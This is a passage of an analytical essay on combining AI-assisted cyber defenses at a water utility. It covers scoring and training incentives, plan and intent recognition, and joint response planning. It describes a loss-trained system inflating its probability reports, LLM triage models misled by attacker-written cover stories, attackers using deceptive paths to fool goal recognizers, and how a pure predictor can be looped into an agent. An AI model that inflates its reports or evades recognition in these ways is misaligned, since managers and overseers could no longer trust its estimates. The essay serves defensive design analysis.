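Connecting the records therefore improved both figures, which isn't guaranteed. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), detectors that combined evidence caught most attacks but raised more false alarms than specialist detectors, which missed several stealthy attacks entirely. Freitas and Gharib are also evaluating their own employer's product, and customers chose which alerts to grade. And because the software starts from a flagged incident, its success isn't evidence of how it would perform at the water utility, where each of the four defenses let its event pass.

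### Accurate reports and useful reports

The utility could train the system that produces its shared picture either to report accurately or to reduce losses. These similar-sounding goals can produce very different systems.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for an attack and 0 for none, so lower is better. If the evidence supports 8% and the system reports *q*, its expected score is 0.08(1 − *q*)² + 0.92*q*². This is smallest when *q* is 0.08, so an honest report gets the best expected score whatever the manager does with it. A system that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Canale's linked design scored 0.10, but an unlinked one scored 0.24, so a system can rank alerts usefully even when its probabilities are barely more accurate than a constant 50%.

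Suppose the utility instead trains the system to minimize losses. An attack that nobody checks costs £1 million, a phone call that would expose it costs £50, and the manager ignores any report below 20%. If the system honestly reports an 8% chance of attack, the manager ignores it and the expected loss is £80,000. A report of 25% would prompt the £50 call, so training will favor reporting 25%.

Kenton and colleagues' test, which asks whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, distinguishes a system trained on losses from one trained on accuracy. If the manager starts checking everything above 5%, further training on losses no longer rewards exaggeration, while a system trained on accuracy reports 8% before and after. By this test, training on losses produces an agent that acts on the world only through its reports to the manager. The exaggeration may serve a good purpose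 in this case. But a manager who notices it will start to discount the reports, further training will inflate them again, and soon nobody will have reliable estimates.

Scoring reports for accuracy can mislead if the reports affect the outcomes used to score them. Suppose the manager locks the account because of a report of 37%, and the attack stops before it does any damage. If the utility scores reports by whether damage followed, a good report looks like a false alarm, and training can favor reports that make events easier to predict. The utility can avoid much of this by scoring estimates of whether an attack was already under way, which investigators can often establish later regardless of what the manager did. Endsley's third level is harder to score, because once somebody acts, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

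An experiment by Canale shows how much the choice of rewards can matter. He trained a small language model to decide whether to close an alert or send it to an analyst, first on labeled examples and then with rewards. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and sending it on earned 0. Closing a real attack lost 1 point and sending it on earned half a point. For an alert with probability *p* of being an attack, closing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it on earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. A model that followed these rewards exactly would close the utility's alert when its probability of being an attack is 37%.

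On attack types withheld from training, the model trained on labels wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts, and six versions trained further with rewards closed between 43% and 86%. A second round of training on labels lowered the figure to 13%. Canale offers the payoffs only as a hypothesis for the increase after rewards, because every trained model stated 90% confidence in every answer, so he had no probabilities to compare. But when all the attack types had appeared in training, one run with rewards reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. I wouldn't rely much on so few runs, but the arithmetic alone is a reason to keep payoffs out of a system that is supposed to report probabilities.

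### Ranking, looking and leaving out

Even a system trained only for accuracy has to put its alerts in some order, and if an analyst reads only ten a day, that order determines which ones get attention. Ranking alerts by probability requires no value judgments, but ranking them by expected harm requires deciding how bad each outcome would be. The two rankings can differ considerably. A 30% chance of losing £10,000 ranks above an 8% chance of losing £1 million by probability, but the expected losses are £3,000 and £80,000. Managers can keep control of this decision by writing down the values themselves and having the system supply only the probabilities.

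Removing alerts is riskier than ranking them. When Canale used language models as a filter at the end of his system, they removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. The models couldn't control accounts or pumps, but their filtering meant that nobody would look at those attacks.

Canale's remedy is to put a fixed policy before the model. The policy sends the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close other alerts only when its stated confidence is high. In three simulated periods, this setup kept 61% of all attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in those periods, but it dismissed four in three new periods.

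Choosing which records to search is closer to planning. Microsoft's system chooses which tables to search and how far back to go, and it searches six tables for a typical incident. It is limited to two rounds of expansion, two rounds of investigation and a capped number of tasks. So a system that combines information across domains can plan an investigation without having an open-ended goal, and reading existing records changes nothing outside the system.

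Installing a new sensor requires authority, may alert the intruder, and lets the system extend its own means, which is one of the six properties of a general agent. More information also helps with almost any aim, so a system trained on losses would have an ongoing use for more sensors. The utility can let the software choose freely among sources people have already opened to it, but require it to ask a person for any new one.

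Fusion always requires deciding which data are relevant. Steinberg and colleagues define the fusion problem as finding the data relevant to an estimate and then using them. When the question is fixed, relevance has a definite meaning. For example, if the question is whether one person caused these four events, a record is relevant if it would change the probability that one person did. There is no such criterion for "What should we be worried about?", so a system that has to answer it needs another source for its judgment of what matters.

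Practical filters are cruder than either. Microsoft's system excludes common infrastructure and trusted services before it chooses what to follow, which saves time but would help an attacker who had compromised a trusted service. Sometimes the designer leaves out a needed measure. In Canale's simulation, some bulk copying of data left traces in only one log and escaped every design that kept to the alert limit. Better links would not have caught it, because there was no signal to link. Canale then added a measure of normal volume for each user, table and hour, which caught 29 of 39 cases.

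### Planted evidence

An attacker can also forge some of the evidence. Suppose the impersonator at the utility files a work order for the pump. Innocent changes to a pump have a work order 90% of the time. If attackers had one only 4.5% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1/20, and the order would lower the probability of an attack from 37% to under 3%. If half of all attackers forge one, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, and the probability falls only to 24%. How much a record should reassure people depends on how easily an attacker could have produced it, and may change once attackers learn which records are reassuring.

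Instruments can mislead in the same way. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring water quality, rates a frozen sensor as easy to detect but false readings within the normal range and slow drift as very hard. A defense that watches one sensor has little evidence in those cases. Joining defenses helps because an attacker who fakes the pressure must also fake the flow and the pump's electricity use consistently. This works only if the sources are separate, and counting three readings from one compromised controller as three pieces of evidence repeats the double-counting mistake.

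Language models add another weakness because they read text that attackers may have written. Canale found that planted commands rarely worked on them but plausible cover stories did, especially when the attacker could see the verdict and try again. Freitas and Gharib also assume that an attacker may control their system's input. A rule that sends high-risk alerts to a person, regardless of what the text contains, gives some protection.

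Attackers can plant alarming evidence, either to draw attention away from another domain or to get the utility to shut down its own pumps. If the shared picture is separate from the controls, this evidence may mislead the manager, but it can't shut anything down by itself. That is a good reason to keep them separate, even if combining them would be faster.

### Sharing findings without pooling the data

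The four defenses may belong to different organizations. An outside firm may run the help desk, while a bank holds the payment records and a telephone company has the call records. Putting all these records in one store would create a tempting target for attackers and a powerful surveillance tool.

Structured transparency is an approach to designing who can learn what from shared data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020) divides it into five parts. Input privacy means a system can process data without revealing it to anyone. Output privacy means people who receive the result can't infer the data from it. Input and output verification let recipients check that the data and the result are trustworthy. Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement.

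Drexler applied the idea to security in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). In his sketch, AI systems work inside a secure boundary with access to rich data and may follow any clue, but they can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions about particular cases, and can ask more if there is substantial evidence of a serious threat, much as a court grants a subpoena. Records can also become unavailable after a set time, and sensitive steps can require several parties to agree. The design resembles his translator, which has wide knowledge and a narrow output. At the utility, the report might name an account, a device and a payment that seem linked and give a probability, without releasing anyone's call history.

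British banks and mobile operators already share information in a similar way. *Scam Signal*, from the mobile industry association GSMA, describes a service that uses live network data to help banks spot customers whom a fraudster is talking into a payment. The service covers 85% of the country's mobile users. GSMA claims that it improves detection by up to 40%, with a false positive rate of "3:1", which presumably means three false alarms for each real scam. These are the industry's own figures, and the usual improvement could be much smaller than 40%, but the service does link phone networks to payments without giving either industry control over the other.

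Limiting what people can see makes errors harder to find. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) notes that privacy can conflict with recipients' need to check what they receive. A manager who gets only the figure 37% can't tell that it should have been 8%. The bank might flag the contractor partly because the help desk firm had flagged him, and the utility would then count the same phone call twice. If every finding carried a coded label for each underlying event, the utility could count each event once without reading the records.

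Drexler himself lists complexity, reliability and trust as challenges that grow with scale. The software inside his boundary also selects which of its findings to send out. When fewer people can see the data, it matters more that the software was trained to be accurate and that auditors are allowed in to check it.

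## Inferring what an attacker intends

Suppose the manager of the water utility has read the combined report and believes that the four events are one attack. The next step, under premise 3, is intent inference, which here means estimating whether the intruder wants to get money, steal data or cut off the town's water. A defense may seem to begin acquiring goals at this step, because it has to reason through the intruder's plan to work out what he wants. If modeling a goal required having one, every defense that was good at inferring goals would already be partway to being a general agent.

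### Planning in reverse

Plan recognition means inferring someone's goal and plan from some of his actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, describe it as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions, while a recognizer starts with actions and looks for the goal. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to the probability of an attack. For a candidate goal *G* and observed steps *O*,

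P(*G* | *O*) is proportional to P(*O* | *G*) × P(*G*).

The prior, P(*G*), is the probability of the goal before anyone sees the steps. The likelihood, P(*O* | *G*), is the probability of the steps if that is the goal. Past incidents can suggest priors, but likelihoods are harder to estimate because nobody has data on how often attackers with a given goal take a given step, such as how often saboteurs call help desks.

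Ramírez and Geffner calculate the likelihoods instead. For each goal, an ordinary planning program finds the lowest-effort plan that includes the observed steps and the lowest-effort plan that doesn't. If avoiding the steps would require much more effort, an intruder with this goal would probably take them. If including them requires more effort, they are a detour and therefore evidence against the goal. The likelihood is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the extra effort needed to avoid the steps. It is 0.5 when *x* is zero, approaches 1 as *x* grows, and approaches 0 when *x* is far below zero. The full formula multiplies *x* by a constant for how strongly people prefer low-effort plans, which is 1 here.

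At noon, somebody has reset the contractor's account at the utility and logged in to it, but hasn't yet touched a payment or a pump. A fraudster could have used any office account, so he could have avoided this one without any extra steps. A data thief would have needed one extra step to avoid it. A saboteur would have needed three, because the contractor's account is one of the few that can reach the pump controls. The following calculation uses invented priors.

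| Aim | Prior | Extra cost of avoiding the steps | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 59% |
| Data theft | 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.146 | 25% |
| Physical disruption | 0.1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 16% |

The products add up to 0.591, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. Fraud is still the most likely aim, but physical disruption has risen from 10% to 16%. The change is small because the steps are not a detour for any of the three aims. Each likelihood is therefore between 0.5 and 1, so the evidence can at most double the odds of one aim against another.

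Detours are more informative. Suppose the intruder then changes the pump setting, which would add four steps to the shortest plan for fraud or theft. The likelihoods for fraud and theft each fall to 0.018, and if the likelihood for disruption stays the same, the posterior probability of disruption rises to 85%. The changed bank details complicate this, because changing them is a detour for a saboteur unless he also wants the money or means it as a distraction. A recognizer can allow for a saboteur who also wants the money by treating the two goals together as another candidate goal.

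Ramírez and Geffner tested their program on problems in which a hacker may break into, vandalize or steal from up to 20 servers, or do some combination of these. Each problem had an average of 15 candidate goals. After the program had seen a tenth of the steps, or about two steps of an 18-step plan, the true goal was always in first place or tied for it, with an average of 1.8 goals in first place. After half the steps, it was always alone in first place. With a fast planner that accepts imperfect plans, each problem took about four seconds.

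But the hacker in this test always followed an optimal plan, the effect of every action was certain, and the program was given the exact starting conditions. The method tolerates some inefficiency. In another example, a walker on a grid wanders towards one of six destinations. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method would have ruled out all six, because no shortest path to any of them fits the route. The newer method first ranks three wrong destinations highest, then identifies the right one after 11 steps.

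### Someone else's goal

To fill in the last row of the table, a program has to find the lowest-cost plan for disrupting the town's water supply, and then the lowest-cost plan that avoids the contractor's account. The recognizer therefore contains a planner that works on the attacker's goal. A chess program similarly searches for its opponent's best reply without adopting the opponent's goal. The attacker's goal is an input to the calculation, and the recognizer doesn't use it after computing the costs.

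*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues in general that a scientist can model agents without being an agent. The paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do to the world) and goal-directedness. It calls a system goal-directed if the system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning, but a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference about which answer is true. Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer is not goal-directed by this definition either, since it plans for the fraudster, the thief and the saboteur in the same way.

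Bengio and colleagues add that a classifier does have a preference if its designers artificially count one class twice. A utility might easily do this because it considers sabotage worse than fraud. In the table, doubling the weight of physical disruption would raise its probability from 16% to 28%. Calling that a goal seems a stretch, because the system still isn't pursuing anything. But the manager would read the 28% as an ordinary probability, when it partly reflects the utility's fear of sabotage.

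Drexler reaches a similar conclusion. One of his examples of a predictive service is a function that takes an agent and a situation and returns the agent's predicted action. More knowledge and better reasoning would improve the predictions, but the service would still be a fixed function, like translation. Ramírez and Geffner also gave their planners time limits, so the planning inside the recognizer is a bounded task.

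Intent inference therefore doesn't require an open-ended goal, but the functions that perform it can be parts of a system that has one. Drexler also lists functions that predict the outcome of an action and people's approval of an outcome, and he describes a car that uses such predictions to steer. A defense could likewise predict the intruder's next step, the result of each countermeasure and the manager's approval of each result. Software that then carried out the countermeasure with the highest predicted approval and repeated the process would be a planner, even though each of its functions only makes predictions.

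### Plans on no list

Most earlier recognizers compared observed actions with a library of known plans. An inventive attacker can evade such a recognizer by using a plan that isn't in the library. Ramírez and Geffner replace the library with a domain theory, which lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. A planner can combine these actions into plans that nobody has written down. If the utility's theory contains each step of a route from the payment system to a pump, the recognizer can find that route even if no intruder has ever used it.

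This handles new combinations of known steps, but the attacker may also use a new step, such as exploiting a flaw in the pump software that only he knows about. No plan built from the theory will include that step.

The attacker may also have an aim that isn't in the table, such as only wanting to use the utility's computers to attack another company. The percentages would still add up to 100, so the manager would read that fraud is 59% likely. If the observed steps are a detour for every listed aim, all the likelihoods will be low, and the system can report that no listed aim fits. But early steps such as a password reset are useful for almost any aim, so this warning may come late.

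Both gaps support the half of premise 4 about competence, because a recognizer can only recognize plans whose actions and aims it can represent.

### Plans designed to mislead

An attacker who knows how a recognizer works can plan to mislead it. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) imagine a convoy taking an important person to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy can head for a wrong destination, which they call simulation (showing the false), or keep to a route that fits several destinations, which they call dissimulation (hiding the real). Masters and Sardina aim both strategies at Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer.

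Neither strategy works once the path gets close enough to the real destination. Let *a* be the shortest distance from the start to the real destination, *b* the shortest distance from the start to a false one, and *c* the shortest distance between the two destinations. The recognizer always ranks the real destination above the false one when the path is within (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2 of the real destination.

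If attack steps behave like distances on a map, the utility can calculate how much notice to expect. Suppose the payment system and the pumps are each 10 steps from the help desk and 6 steps from each other. The intruder can hide his interest in the pumps until he is (6 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 3 steps away. If the utility separates the two systems so that they are 12 steps apart, he can hide it only until he is 6 steps away, which gives the utility twice the notice. But Masters and Sardina point out that when destinations are easier to tell apart, a false move towards one of them also becomes convincing earlier.

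They tested the strategies on 50 problems using maps from computer games, with three false destinations added to each. The shortest paths had an average cost of 215.9. Going to a false destination first raised this to 375.2, or 74% more, but the best ambiguous paths cost only 248.7, about 15% more. Both kinds misled the recognizer at every point tested before deception became impossible. Ordinary shortest paths could also mislead it by accident. Halfway to the point where deception became impossible, the recognizer did not yet rate the real destination as the most likely for 40% of them.

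A 15% detour probably adds little delay for software that can take a step every few seconds, although each extra step is another chance to set off an alarm. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues) extends deception from maps to planning problems in general.

Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer who doesn't expect deception. A more suspicious observer could give less weight to clues that are easy to fake, but they cite João Hespanha's argument that an observer who doesn't know what to believe has to decide as if he had observed nothing. If the utility knew that the clues were worthless, it would go back to its priors of 70%, 20% and 10%, and be no worse off than without intent inference. A wrong inference made with high confidence could do more damage, by sending the staff to guard the payments while the intruder is three steps from a pump.

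### Language models as recognizers

People have to write a domain theory, and they will leave things out. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about break-ins might fill some of the gaps. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave leading models standard goal recognition problems without training them for the task. Some models improved as they saw more steps, and after seeing them all came close to the accuracy of an established method that looks for conditions every plan for a goal must meet. Other models kept to what their general knowledge made likely, however much evidence they saw. At the utility, a model of this second kind might keep reporting fraud while the intruder turned off the pumps.

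*IntentMiner* (2025) reports better results on an easier problem. It uses language models to infer what users want from the tools their AI assistants call. These users had no reason to disguise their intentions. In most cases, the method scored above 83% for agreement with the user's real intent. Three other language models graded the results, and their scores differed by less than four percentage points, though similar models may make the same mistakes. *IntentMiner* presents the technique as an attack on users' privacy, so intent inference is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

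Research on attackers has mostly inferred things like their techniques or their aversion to risk, rather than their goals. Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, used language models to match a network sensor's logs to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. But a technique such as password theft fits all three aims in the table. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025) found that models could infer attackers' aversion to risk from their decisions in realistic exercises, though the range of participants was limited. That could help the utility guess whether a warning would scare off an intruder, but not what the intruder wants.

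None of this work measures how often a model can identify the aim of an intruder who is trying to hide it, which is what the utility most needs to know. Both studies of attackers nevertheless suggest, as a future step, defenses that adjust in real time to what the model infers. Such a system would act on inferred intent before anyone knows how reliable the inference is.

### Prediction without action

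Bengio and colleagues argue that today's language models are a poor basis for pure prediction, because developers usually train them further to follow instructions and earn approval, which gives them goals. They propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate causal theories and weigh each by its simplicity and how well it explains the data. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory would halve its prior probability. The other part would answer questions with probabilities averaged over all the theories.

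Given the utility's records, such a system would consider theories in which the caller is a fraudster, a saboteur or a real contractor with a new phone. It would still account for the less likely theories after identifying the most likely one. Bengio and colleagues consider this a safety advantage, because an action that is harmless under the most likely theory may be disastrous under the second most likely.

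The design includes several safeguards against hidden goals. The system learns from a fixed set of data and gets no feedback from the effects of its answers. Each question has one correct probability, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its consequences. It also keeps no memory between questions, which prevents it from pursuing a goal across them.

The predictor's lack of memory is a problem for defense because an attack can last for days. The utility could include the whole log in every question, which would keep the memory in a form people can read. But if the defense acts automatically on the answers, the log will soon include the results of the defense's own actions. Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding a Scientist AI's outputs and new observations into its next question can turn it into an agent. A predictor that may be harmless while a person reads its answers could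 therefore become the core of an agent when software carries them out.

They also argue that simplicity counts against theories that contain hidden goals. If a hidden goal takes ten extra bits to describe, the theory's prior falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This argument seems weaker for a model of attackers, which already has to describe how someone plans a break-in. A hidden goal could reuse that description and might need few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem needs more research. Scientist AI is still a plan, and they say researchers have tried the methods behind it only on short theories in particular fields.

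### Forecasts that change events

Even a predictor without goals can influence events if people act on its forecasts. Suppose the manager locks the contractor's account whenever the forecast chance of pump damage tonight is at least 20%. If the manager leaves the account alone, the intruder will probably take the money and go, and the chance of damage is 10%. If the manager locks it, the intruder realizes he has little time left and switches to a second account, and the chance of damage is 40%.

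Forecasts of 10% and 40% are then both correct, because the manager does nothing after the first and locks the account after the second. Researchers call this performative prediction, and Bengio and colleagues worry that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to give. Accuracy alone can't determine which forecast the utility gets, even though the 40% forecast makes damage four times as likely.

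Training on live results can make this worse. When a forecast equals the true probability *p*, its average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), and lower scores are better. The 10% forecast scores 0.09 and the 40% forecast scores 0.24, so training would favor the 10% forecast, which does less harm. But if locking the account made damage 95% likely, the 95% forecast would score about 0.05, and training would favor it even though it makes damage almost certain.

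Training on fixed historical data removes this incentive, but the question still has two correct answers. Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the answer had no effect, for example because somebody deleted it at once. The only correct answer is then 10%. The utility could also ask for the chance of damage if it locks the account, and the manager would see from the two figures that locking it is a mistake.

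The remedy works only if the imagined situation is consistent with what the system has learned. If the system's model gives that situation zero probability, any answer is consistent with Bayes' rule. A defense that acts on every forecast would also produce few examples of what happens when nobody acts, so questions about inaction may become harder to answer as the defense becomes more automatic.

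### Acting to find out

A defense can also act to learn the intruder's aim. The utility might plant a folder of false invoices and a set of false pump diagrams, then watch which one the intruder opens. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) points out that earlier methods assume a passive observer, and that an active one has to combine planning and recognition more closely. The planner in Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer only works out the attacker's possible actions, but an active recognizer also has to plan its own. It therefore needs some authority to act, even if its only goal is to answer one question.

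People can get part of the same benefit by setting the bait in advance. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a defender who builds a realistic decoy system to identify the language model and supporting software behind an automated attack. The defender sees only the network requests and commands that reach the decoy, not the attacker's machine or the model's reasoning. The method identifies the attacker's tools rather than his goal, but a fixed decoy could also help distinguish fraudsters from saboteurs. It would be less flexible than an active recognizer, but the utility wouldn't have to let software decide what to do to an intruder.

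### Turning the model around

A recognizer that can predict an attacker's plan can also produce one. To calculate the extra effort of three steps in the table, the planner has to find the easiest way to disrupt the utility's water supply. Anyone who could read the planner's calculations would have an attack plan made for this utility. The domain theory would also help an intruder, because it describes every route the staff know of from a telephone call to a pump.

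Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could go further and turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out each answer with other software, and reporting the results in the next question. The goal could be sabotage, but it could also be "keep this utility safe". The utility's own staff could then build a unified planner from a recognizer and a simple loop, perhaps thinking they had only automated a few responses.

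One protection is to limit what the recognizer outputs. Ramírez and Geffner's method needs only two plan costs for each aim, so the program can delete the plans and release only the percentages. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. This would be difficult at the utility, because the manager could sensibly ask "How could he reach the pump from here?" but answering the same question for the intruder would be dangerous. The check would have to take into account who was asking, which may be hard to establish because this intruder got in by impersonating a contractor.

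Releasing only percentages also makes the recognizer less useful, because a manager who sees a 16% chance of physical disruption will want to know why and which door to lock. The utility could show the intruder's most likely next step without the rest of the route. That would usually be enough to decide what to lock, and anyone who stole the report would learn only one step of the plan.

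## Choosing responses across domains

The utility's manager now has a probability that an attack is under way and an estimate of what the intruder wants. The manager must next choose how to respond, and the best response in one domain can depend on the responses in the others. Under Premise 3, closing the gaps between defenses requires joint responses as well as shared information. A small example supports this premise, although the remedy there is much simpler than a unified planner.

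### Two defenses that have to act together

Suppose the probability of an attack is 37% based on the combined reports, and two defenses can respond. The identity defense, which monitors account logins, can lock the contractor's account. The plant defense, which monitors the industrial controls, can switch the pumps to manual operation.

Locking the account without switching to manual control warns the intruder, who hurries to do what damage he can at the pumps through other access. Switching to manual control without locking the account ties up the plant's staff and leaves him free to use the account elsewhere. Doing both leaves him little to attack. The losses below are invented and include the disruption each response causes to the utility's own work.

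| Response | Loss if there is an attack | Loss if there is none | Expected loss at 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Lock the account only | 130 | 5 | 51.25 |
| Switch to manual only | 110 | 15 | 50.15 |
| Both act | 10 | 20 | 16.3 |

Acting together has an expected loss of 0.37 × 10 + 0.63 × 20 = 16.3, less than half the loss from doing nothing. But either defense would make things worse by acting alone, so if the software in each domain compares only its own two options, both will wait.

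Better information about the attack wouldn't help, because each defense lacks assurance about what the other will do. Even if the shared picture showed an attack with certainty, acting alone would bring a loss of 130 or 110, compared with 100 for waiting. At a 37% chance of attack, locking the account is better than waiting if the chance that the plant defense also switches is above about 30%, and switching is better if the chance of a lock is above about 27%.

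The managers can provide that assurance with a rule. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the expected loss is 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) if both defenses act and 100*p* if neither does. These are equal when *p* is 20/110, or about 18%. So the managers tell both defenses to act whenever the shared estimate is above 18%, and at 37% both act. Nobody has to infer anything during the attack, and neither defense needs control over the other.

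The rule works best if both defenses use the same figure. If each calculated its own, one might get 19% and act while the other got 17% and waited. At 18%, locking alone has an expected loss of 27.5, compared with about 18 if both act or neither does. The rule can still help when some messages are lost. If the identity defense always receives the 37% report, following the rule is better than doing nothing as long as the report reaches the plant defense more than 41% of the time.

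### Nearly ten million responses

Two defenses with two actions each have four joint responses, while ten defenses with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. A manager who considered one per second without stopping would need 113 days to consider them all.

A playbook needs only one good response for each situation, not a list of every possible response, but the staff can be sure that a response is the best only if they can compare it with the others. The number of situations also multiplies. If each of the ten defenses can report that its domain is quiet, suspicious or under attack, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of reports, even ignoring the order in which they arrive.

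The problem is easier than these numbers suggest if most of the defenses hardly affect one another. When every interaction involves just two defenses, there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations of actions each, so the staff have to estimate 1,125 joint effects instead of nearly ten million. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe earlier methods that use a map of which decision-makers' actions depend on each other. The computation these methods require grows exponentially with how interconnected the map is. If the ten defenses form a chain in which each affects only its neighbors, a computer can find the best joint response by working along the chain, which takes about 225 comparisons.

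### Why planning for a team is harder

So far each defense has made one choice, at one moment. But an attack takes many steps, and at each step every defense may have information that the others lack. In the early 2000s, computer scientists worked out how hard this kind of planning is.

They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a single decision-maker. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. A policy specifies what to do in every case. The formal question is whether any policy can earn an expected total reward of at least *K* within a fixed number of steps.

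If the decision-maker always knows the state, this problem is in the class P, so the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. If the decision-maker has only partial information, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Known exact methods for this case take exponential time in the worst case.

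*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) extended the model to teams. Each member chooses its actions using only its own observations, while the reward depends on what everyone does. The paper proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for teams of two or more. This means no method can solve every such problem in time that grows only as a power of its size. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

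The number of possible policy combinations grows quickly with time, even for two simple defenses. Suppose each defense observes "quiet" or "suspicious" once an hour and then either acts or waits. Over three hours, each defense can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories of observations. A policy chooses an action for each history, so each defense has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible policies, and the pair has about 268 million combinations. A fourth hour raises that number to 2⁶⁰, which is more than a billion billion.

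A single controller that received both sets of observations would have even more possible policies, but it wouldn't have to compare complete policies. It could start with the last hour, find the best pair of actions for each possible history, and then work backwards. This takes 4,368 evaluations for three hours and about 70,000 for four. Two separate defenses can't plan this way, because the best action for the identity defense after a suspicious login depends on what the plant defense will do, which depends on observations that the identity defense never receives. Practical methods are more efficient than comparing every combination, but the theorem rules out a method that is fast in all cases.

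Bernstein and colleagues' proof shows where the difficulty comes from. In the problem they construct, two players each learn one position on a grid and choose a type of tile for it without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if they choose different tiles for the same position, or if they choose tiles for neighboring positions that the rules don't allow side by side. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the players need only 40 steps to learn their positions. But to be sure of never losing a point, they must have agreed beforehand on a tile for each of the 1,048,576 squares.

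That agreement has to cover every situation in advance because the team members can't talk once they start acting. Writing it is hard, but following it takes no thought. Goldman and Zilberstein likewise assume that team members can share everything while they plan and lose contact only when they act. So these results show that for some problems nobody can find the best plan in a reasonable time, but they are no argument against letting separate defenses carry out a good plan.

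A utility needs only a decent plan, but Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof by other researchers that even approximating the best plan is, in the worst case, as hard as finding it. They also identify special kinds of team problem that are much easier, some of them in P. In the simplest kind, each member's actions affect only its own part of the world and the team's reward is the sum of the members' separate rewards, so each member can solve its own problem alone.

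A defense against an intelligent attacker probably isn't of that simplest kind. Locking an account has no direct effect on a pump, but it affects the intruder, who may then tamper with the pump. Accidents in the two domains could be independent, but an opponent who responds to a defense in one domain by attacking the other makes events in the two domains dependent.

### What a team and a single agent have in common

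The defenses could try to solve this by sending each other messages, but Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding messages doesn't make the worst case any easier if they may have a drawback, such as using bandwidth or revealing information to a competitor. For example, an intruder who can read the utility's internal messages would learn about the lock before it happened.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, consider the opposite extreme, in which messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and without errors. They also assume that all team members have the same objective and no private ones. Under these conditions, telling the others everything is at least as good as any other way of communicating. Even if another policy involves silence or lies, members who share everything can work out what each of them would have said and done under that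 policy, and then act the same way.

Once the team's members share all their information, their problem becomes that of a single decision-maker. This decision-maker's observation is the list of all the members' observations, and its action is the list of all their actions.

| Who decides | Information | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | Complete | P-complete |
| One decision-maker | Partial | PSPACE-complete |
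| Team whose messages are costly or impossible | Partial | NEXP-complete |
| Team whose messages are free and perfect | Partial, even when combined | PSPACE-complete |
| Team whose messages are free and perfect | Complete when combined | P-complete |

A team of perfectly communicating services could do anything that a single controller could do. Dividing a system into ten services therefore doesn't limit its behavior if they share all their information and one objective. Anyone who would fear a unified planner with a given goal and set of controls should be just as afraid of ten such services with the same goal and controls.

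But the equivalence doesn't show that the ten services are a general agent. In this literature, an agent is anything that selects actions based on observations, and its policy may be a list written in advance. The theorem also holds for any fixed number of steps. A team that works on one incident for six hours is equivalent to a single agent that does the same, and the conversion adds no later steps, new actions or broader objective. Joining the defenses combines their breadth and authority, which are two of the six properties of a general agent. The other four stay as the designers set them: the openness of the goal, the planning horizon, the memory that lasts beyond the incident and the ability to acquire new means.

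Because the theorem assumes a single objective, it also doesn't rule out Drexler's point that services can have opposed tasks. The theorem wouldn't apply if a utility scored its identity defense only on how rarely it locks out genuine staff, and its plant defense only on the water supply. These defenses would be less like one agent, but they would also be worse at defending the utility. The identity defense would get its best score by never locking any account, including the contractor's, which would bring back the problem that the 18% rule solved.

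Two systems that behave identically may still differ in how easily people can supervise them, because staff can read or block messages between separate services. Blocking a message breaks the equivalence, since the theorem requires every message to get through. Dividing a defense into services adds safety only where someone checks or restricts the messages between them.

### From alerts to a standing planner

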